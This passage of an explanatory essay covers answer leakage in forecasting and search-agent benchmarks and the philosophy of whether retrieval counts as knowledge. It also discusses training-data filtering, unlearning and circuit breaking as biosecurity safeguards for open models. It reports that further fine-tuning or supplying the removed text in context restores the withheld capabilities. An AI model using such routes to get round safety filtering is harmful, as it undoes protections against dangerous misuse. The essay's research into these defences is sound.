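Even a partial leak can help a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, worked out the effect for leaks through training, and the same arithmetic applies to search. If a leak moves a forecast by a share w of the distance from its honest value to the true outcome, then:

squared error with leak = (1 − w)² × squared error without leak

Suppose an event happens, and a model without leaked information would have given it a probability of 0.4. The squared error of that forecast is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. If a hint in the search results moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

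Cleaning the search results does not remove outcomes that a model learned in training. A common check for this leakage compares a model's forecasts of events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested the check on five leading models using only questions that were settled after the cutoffs, so none could have memorized an outcome. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, a pattern that auditors would normally read as leakage. This happens because models know more about the period just before their cutoff, and that knowledge gets less useful as time passes.

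### Filtering the web by date

Before a forecasting agent reads a web page, a language model can check the page for information from after the forecast date. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 61 past forecasting questions, with and without such a filter, in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*. The filter lowered the models' scores by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.4 fell from 64.4 to 33.1.

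Most of this drop probably came from blocking the answers, since the models otherwise had unrestricted access to today's web. But the filter receives the correct answer and removes pages that strongly imply it, so it can also remove an early forecast because the forecast turned out to be right. This leaves the agent with less evidence than a forecaster had at the time.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) avoided this in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* by having a model judge only whether each page's text was public before the forecast date, without giving it the question or answer. Their test, FABench, has 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. Agents could search an offline archive of about 20 million news pages, the screened live web, or both. The table shows scores for four of the eight models. Always answering 50 percent scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100.

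| Model | No search | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

The archive contains only pages captured before 1 July, so it can't leak later events. On its own, it provided about four-fifths of the gain from using both sources, so most of the improvement came from legitimate evidence. All eight models did slightly better with the screened web than with the archive, possibly because of better coverage, a few remaining leaks, or both.

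### Choosing a remedy

Blocking sites known to contain test answers keeps a test close to ordinary web use, but new copies of the answers can appear elsewhere. A long blocklist can also remove useful pages, particularly if it includes a site as large as GitHub. Results remain hard to repeat because the rest of the web keeps changing.

Date filters have the same weakness, and researchers disagree about how well they work. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found the Brave search engine's filter "quite reliable", though each page's content still needed a second check. *FutureSim* (2026) instead used a fixed collection of 7.36 million news articles because of problems with date filtering in search services such as Brave.

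A frozen collection, such as the one Chen and colleagues built for BrowseComp-Plus, makes a test repeatable, but agents can find only what the builders collected. On FABench, adding the screened web to the news archive helped most on questions about technology, health and culture. Wang and colleagues suggest that those questions often depend on company and regulator websites that a news archive may lack.

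Existing web archives are only a partial substitute. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, returns errors when an agent follows a link to a page the archive never saved, and limits how fast anyone can use it. Freezing the web also leaves in place any copies of a test that were already online. *OWE-Bench* acknowledges that fixing the date of its own copy of the web does not control search rankings or what a model already knows.

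It is also uncertain how well results from a frozen collection predict performance on the live web. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, concludes that this still needs direct testing. Chai and colleagues report a strong correlation between their scores and those on a live forecasting test, but they used a filtered version of the live web, so their result may not hold for frozen collections.

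When test questions are private, models have no public answer key to find, but outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes or repeat the test. Questions are also difficult to keep private. Users had to request access to HLE and GPQA, yet Han and colleagues found unrestricted copies that other people had uploaded. Some copies lacked the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep a test out of their training data. An agent's searches can also reveal the wording of a private question to the search company.

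Asking models to forecast events that have not happened yet prevents leaked outcomes, because no page can contain them. But testers must wait for the results, and models tested in different months usually answer different questions, which makes their scores hard to compare.

Search logs let others look for contamination after a test. *Agent2World* (2025) checked everything its research agent retrieved for any run of ten words or symbols that also appeared in the correct solutions. It found none in 50 tasks, but this check would miss a reworded answer. Wang and colleagues could examine every step of Tongyi Deep Research, but for Gemini they had only the final answers, summaries and a list of the pages visited.

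Publishing complete logs can also spread a test's questions and answers to new websites, where later agents may find them. Han and colleagues warned of this risk but released their own complete logs. For commercial agents, they suggest publishing summaries of the searches instead, which would reveal less of the test but give outsiders less to check.

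## Whether a system knows what it can look up

The model with the December 2025 cutoff names Andy Burnham as prime minister only when it can search. Tests can't settle whether the system knew he was prime minister before it searched, because that depends on what counts as knowing. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about people who rely on notebooks.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a person's mind can include things outside the body. In their main example, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

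Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Philosophers call this a standing belief. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto had the same standing belief before he opened his notebook:

1. Information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, especially in guiding what a person does.
2. Whether the information is inside or outside the head makes no difference in itself.
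3. The address in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as the address in Inga's memory plays for her.
4. Otto therefore believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, even while the notebook is closed.

Step 2 relies on what Clark later called the parity principle, which holds that a process in the outside world is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened in the head. Tetris players, for example, can rotate a falling block in their minds, which takes about a second, or press a button that rotates it on the screen in about 0.3 seconds. They press the button partly to find out whether the block will fit. Most people would call the same rotation thinking if a brain implant did it, so Clark and Chalmers count the on-screen rotation as thinking too.

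Most of the objections they discuss concern step 3. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, and he can't read it in the shower, but a surgeon could also damage Inga's memory, and she can't consult it while she is asleep. A common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns the address when he looks. Clark replies in *Memento's Revenge* that one could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. In both cases, the extra step complicates the explanation without improving it.

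Applying this argument to a language model also requires assuming that information in the weights can count as belief or knowledge. If it can, then by parity a document in the system's collection might count too. In that case, a system with the government page in its collection would believe that Burnham is prime minister before anyone asked.

Unlike Otto, who has no other memory of the address, the model has weights that already support a different answer, so the system would hold two conflicting beliefs about who is prime minister.

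### A private collection and the live web

Clark and Chalmers do not count every source of information as part of the mind. They list four features of Otto's notebook that make it a clear case:

- **Constant use.** Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- **Easy access.** He can get the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** He accepts what he finds without checking it.
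- **Past endorsement.** He accepted the information earlier, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed something in the past for it to count as a belief, since people may acquire some beliefs without doing so. They also thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions for most people. Clark later dropped the past endorsement condition but judged that Google on a phone would still fail, because people don't automatically trust what they find there.

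The conditions can be applied to two kinds of retrieval system, although none of this was about AI. Suppose one company's assistant searches a fixed collection of approved documents for every question, while another assistant searches the live web only when its model triggers a search.

The company's assistant passes the test of constant use because its program always retrieves. The web assistant may fail it, since in Kale's tests GPT-5 answered some questions from memory when it should have searched, as if Otto had answered without checking his notebook. Clark and Chalmers say that such lapses weaken the case for counting the source as part of a person's beliefs.

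How easily a system can look up an answer depends on the question as well as the source. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose connection to her own memory is poor. She still believes what she can recall slowly, but this becomes doubtful if she has to struggle and often fails. Finding an answer stated directly in one approved document is like Lucy's slow recall. Answering the BrowseComp-Plus questions is more like her struggle, since GPT-5 needed many searches for each one and still often failed. That test used a fixed collection, so fixing the documents does not guarantee easy access. On the live web, a page can also disappear or drop in the rankings between searches.

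Requiring automatic endorsement has the odd result that a gullible model meets the condition better than a careful person does. A careful person doesn't trust everything on the web, but GPT-5.5 nearly always adopted a false answer when a single sentence in its input supported it. It rarely did so when prompted to rely on its own knowledge. By this condition, changing the prompt would remove the documents from the system's beliefs, even though the documents and the weights stayed the same.

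The two assistants differ most on past endorsement. Staff approved the company's documents, although the model did not. Nobody connected with the web assistant has approved most of the pages it might find, and some may be only a minute old. If past endorsement were not required, a system could count as believing a new page before processing any of it. The notes that some chatbots save from earlier conversations are probably the closest match to Otto's notebook, since the model wrote them itself.

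The case for counting retrieved facts as standing knowledge is therefore much stronger for the private collection than for the web. Whether they count is also a matter of degree, which Clark and Chalmers accept for people too.

### Part of the mind or only connected to it

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reject the whole approach. They joke that, according to Clark, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is "coupled" to a mathematician. They point out that being connected to something is different from being part of it. For example, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are connected to the muscle but are not part of it.

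Adams and Aizawa argue that a theory of the mind has to say what makes a process cognitive, and they propose two requirements. A cognitive process must involve content whose meaning, unlike that of written words, does not come from social convention. It must also work the way cognitive processes work, and the evidence suggests that brains process information very differently from notebooks and other tools.

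Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that a single nerve cell doesn't think either, yet it belongs to a system that does. The conditions on Otto's notebook are meant to establish when an object belongs to such a system, not to show that the object can think. Clark also doubts that all the processes inside the brain work alike. As for conventional meaning, he points out that people can reason with a mental picture of overlapping circles, in which the overlap has its meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains how people came to have such pictures, but not what gives the picture in someone's head its meaning.

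The pencil objection doesn't bear on the practical question about language models, because nobody has to claim that a web page knows anything. But Clark assumes in his reply that there is already a thinking system for the page to join, and part of the disagreement is whether a language model is one. The requirement about meaning doesn't clearly separate weights from documents either. A model's weights come from training on human text, so a critic who rejects documents because their meaning is conventional may have to reject the weights as well.

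The point about different processes is more useful. A network copies a name from a passage partly by different means from those it uses to recall one, and the experiments on knowledge conflict showed that copying and recall can give different results. That is a good reason to measure them separately, whatever one decides about minds.

### Access without belief

Weiskopf (2008), in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, makes an objection that applies more directly to retrieval. When people learn something new, they usually update related beliefs without effort, but notebook entries don't change in this way.

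In Weiskopf's example, Waldo has occasional memory loss and writes in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street. He later learns, and remembers, that the museum no longer exists. If he also remembered that the museum café made good lattes, he would stop believing that anyone could buy one there. But the address in his notebook does not change. Otto might have the address on page 10 and a note about the demolition on page 20. If both entries are beliefs, Otto's beliefs are plainly inconsistent, and this will happen more often with a larger notebook.

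A document collection has the same problem on a much larger scale. After the government page naming Burnham is added, the collection still contains a 2025 article naming Starmer. If everything in the collection counted as belief, nearly every large retrieval system would believe many contradictions. In an online discussion, *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Weiskopf suggests that a memory may be just an accessible trace of information, while "being a belief requires more". On this view, the documents are at most something like memory.

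Weiskopf accepts that an external record could count as part of a person's beliefs if someone kept it consistent. Waldo could check every page whenever he learned something, or a future device could update its contents together with the brain. An operator could likewise remove outdated pages or mark them as replaced. A defender of extended belief might say that contradictions only have to be resolved when the information is needed, for instance by comparing the dates on two conflicting pages. Models do this only some of the time, and a system can't do it if it retrieves only the older page.

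A model's weights don't meet Weiskopf's standard very well either. Telling a model about Burnham leaves its weights unchanged, and *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* found that models seemed to store a fact separately even when it followed from two others. If a system must keep itself consistent to have beliefs, the objection applies to much of what is in the weights as well as to the documents.

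Philosophers also disagree about how much a system's internal workings matter to whether it has beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes two main approaches. Representationalists hold that believing something typically requires an internal representation of it that is ready for use in reasoning and action. Dispositionalists hold that belief depends on the pattern of behavior, so an alien who talked and acted just like a person would have beliefs whatever was in its head. A dispositionalist has less reason to care whether an answer comes from the weights or from a document, but would expect consistent behavior across many situations, not just one correct answer.

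### Five definitions of knowledge

Even if a system believes something, it may not know it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would mean for a language model:

| Definition | A language model knows a statement if |
|---|---|
| True belief | The statement is true, and the model has high confidence in it and in everything that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it |
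| Justified true belief | The statement is true, the model has high confidence in it, and there is a justification, such as sound reasoning |
| Knowledge as basic | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Intellectual virtue | The statement is true, and the model believes it only because of a process that aims at the truth |
| Useful prediction | The model probably has true beliefs about both the statement and its relevant consequences |

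Before it searches, the model with the December 2025 cutoff is confident that Starmer is prime minister, so it fails every definition that requires belief. The exception is the knowledge bank, which Fierro and colleagues discuss as a possible part of the network. A document collection would be a more literal version. By that definition, the system would count as knowing about Burnham before any search, but it might also count as "knowing" that Starmer is still prime minister if the collection included an old article.

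The researchers also surveyed about 100 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The knowledge bank definition, under which unread documents most easily count as knowledge, was among the least popular. Both groups tended to reject it, including 84 percent of the philosophers. The intellectual virtue definition was the most popular, with 62 percent of philosophers and 57 percent of computer scientists agreeing with it.

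Intellectual virtue is also very hard to test. For a fact taken from the input, Fierro and colleagues would require a reliable source and evidence from inside the network that the model used it. Current methods can't dependably provide that internal evidence. A citation to the government page is not enough to show justification either, because the citation experiments showed that a model can cite a page it did not need for its answer.

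Defining knowledge as true belief can be too strict. When Fierro and colleagues questioned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it correctly answered that platypuses are mammals, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. These answers contradict each other, so by the strict definition the model did not know that platypuses are mammals. But many people would give the same three answers, and nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The definition based on useful prediction is less strict, and the researchers judged that the model met it.

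In a 2024 survey, 54 percent of the philosophers surveyed said language models don't know things now, and 11 percent said they do. The computer scientists split almost evenly, 31 to 34 percent. In both groups, more people thought language models could have knowledge in theory. The results can't show what the same people would say about current models.

### Facts left out of training

The choice of definition matters in practice when developers deliberately keep information from a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing certain biology texts from the training data would make open models safer. Anyone can download and modify an open model, so its developer can't rely on monitoring or blocking particular requests.

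The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to restore some harmless documents in the last phase of training. They tested the models on public questions that experts had designed as a less harmful stand-in for dangerous information.

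A model could score 46 percent on the original four-option test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

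They then wrote another 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models lacked the information without the abstracts but did well when the relevant one was in the input. In this way they resemble the models described earlier that rely on an external database for facts.

The test mainly measured reading, because the researchers designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract. It did not require the models to find the right document or combine several. Search agents use their existing knowledge to write queries, so filtering might also make a model worse at finding the missing information, but this experiment did not test that.

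### Unlearning and relearning from the input

Developers can also try to remove information after training, which is called unlearning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect unlearning would not stop a model from using the information again. In simplified form, their claim is:

M(question) ≈ M′(context + question)

When a model that has undergone unlearning gets the right context in its input, it gives about the same answer as the original model would have given without that context. Researchers call this "ununlearning".

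One example is a model that has unlearned what a tiger is but still has the concepts of a cat, of being big and of having stripes. A user can explain to it that a tiger is a big, striped cat. Developers could remove the concept of stripes too, but then the model would have trouble with zebras. No unlearning method can do better than never training on tigers, and even a model never trained on them could learn the concept from the user's explanation.

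Shumailov and colleagues define knowledge as any information available to the model, including "evidence available for retrieval", so by definition unlearning can't remove knowledge that a search would find. Their practical argument, which the open-book results from O'Brien and colleagues support, doesn't depend on this definition. It applies to unlearning that aims to prevent harmful uses. They leave aside unlearning that removes someone's personal data for privacy.

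The tiger example makes the problem look simpler than it often is. One sentence is enough to define a tiger, but a complicated skill may need far more explanation, which the user has to find somewhere. The paper also has no experiments measuring how much context a model would need.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. O'Brien and colleagues tried another approach, circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of chosen topics. Models trained on filtered data and given circuit breaking resisted answering even when the answer was in the input, but no combination of methods withstood both further training on the removed subject and text that supplied the answers.

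### What filtering still achieves

Filtering makes the missing information harder to put back into the weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, whereas earlier protections typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, but think collecting good training text could be a larger obstacle than the computation.

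In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to the removed subject. Models protected only by circuit breaking quickly began to answer the questions again, while the filtered models did not improve. Both kinds of model had done badly on closed-book tests, but the models with circuit breaking must still have had much of the information in their weights, which those tests did not reveal.

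Filtering also gives the operator of a closed system more control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive documents in a separate database and let the model search it only for trusted users. This doesn't work for a model that people run on their own computers, where they can supply any document they have.

The researchers also note that if a search tool can find harmful information, a person could use the tool without the model. This is true but probably understates what a model adds, since a model can explain a difficult text to someone who would not understand it alone.

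Filtering training data seems to work for specific facts but not for general behavior. A model doesn't need precise information to be abusive, for example, and other researchers found that filtering abusive text did not reliably make models safer. The evidence on facts comes from small models that had no chatbot training and were tested on multiple-choice questions. More capable models might work out some of the missing facts from the science that remains in their training data.

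### Which meaning of "know" to use

An audit of a model's weights should not count documents as part of what the model knows. A developer about to release an open model needs to know what anyone who downloads it could get from the weights alone. Closed-book tests that vary the wording and give the model room to reason are a start, but the circuit-breaking result shows that they can miss information that a little more training would bring back. The auditor should therefore train a copy of the model further and test it again. A model that passes may still answer the same questions once a user gives it the right text, so passing is not evidence that every product built on it will be safe.

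For a claim about a deployed product, the documents it can retrieve should count, and the relevant limit is the effective boundary. Anyone can test the claim "This assistant can name the current prime minister" without deciding whether the assistant has beliefs. Such a claim should include the date, the sources and the search settings. It may also have to specify the user, since a company that restricts a database to trusted customers is offering two products with different boundaries, even if both use the same weights. The conditions from Clark and Chalmers are still useful as practical questions, particularly whether the system always consults its documents and can easily find the right one.

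A correct answer, wherever it came from, is not enough evidence that a model understands something. The definitions based on true belief and useful prediction suggest that checking the consequences is a reasonable test. After the model reads the government page and names Burnham, a tester can ask whether Starmer is still in office and who now appoints government ministers. If the model then drafts a letter to "Prime Minister Starmer", it has copied a name without using what follows from it. A model will not necessarily do worse on such a test with retrieved facts than with remembered ones. *ImplicitHop* found that models combined facts in their input far more reliably than facts from memory, so a model may draw the right conclusions from a page it has just retrieved but not from something it learned in training.
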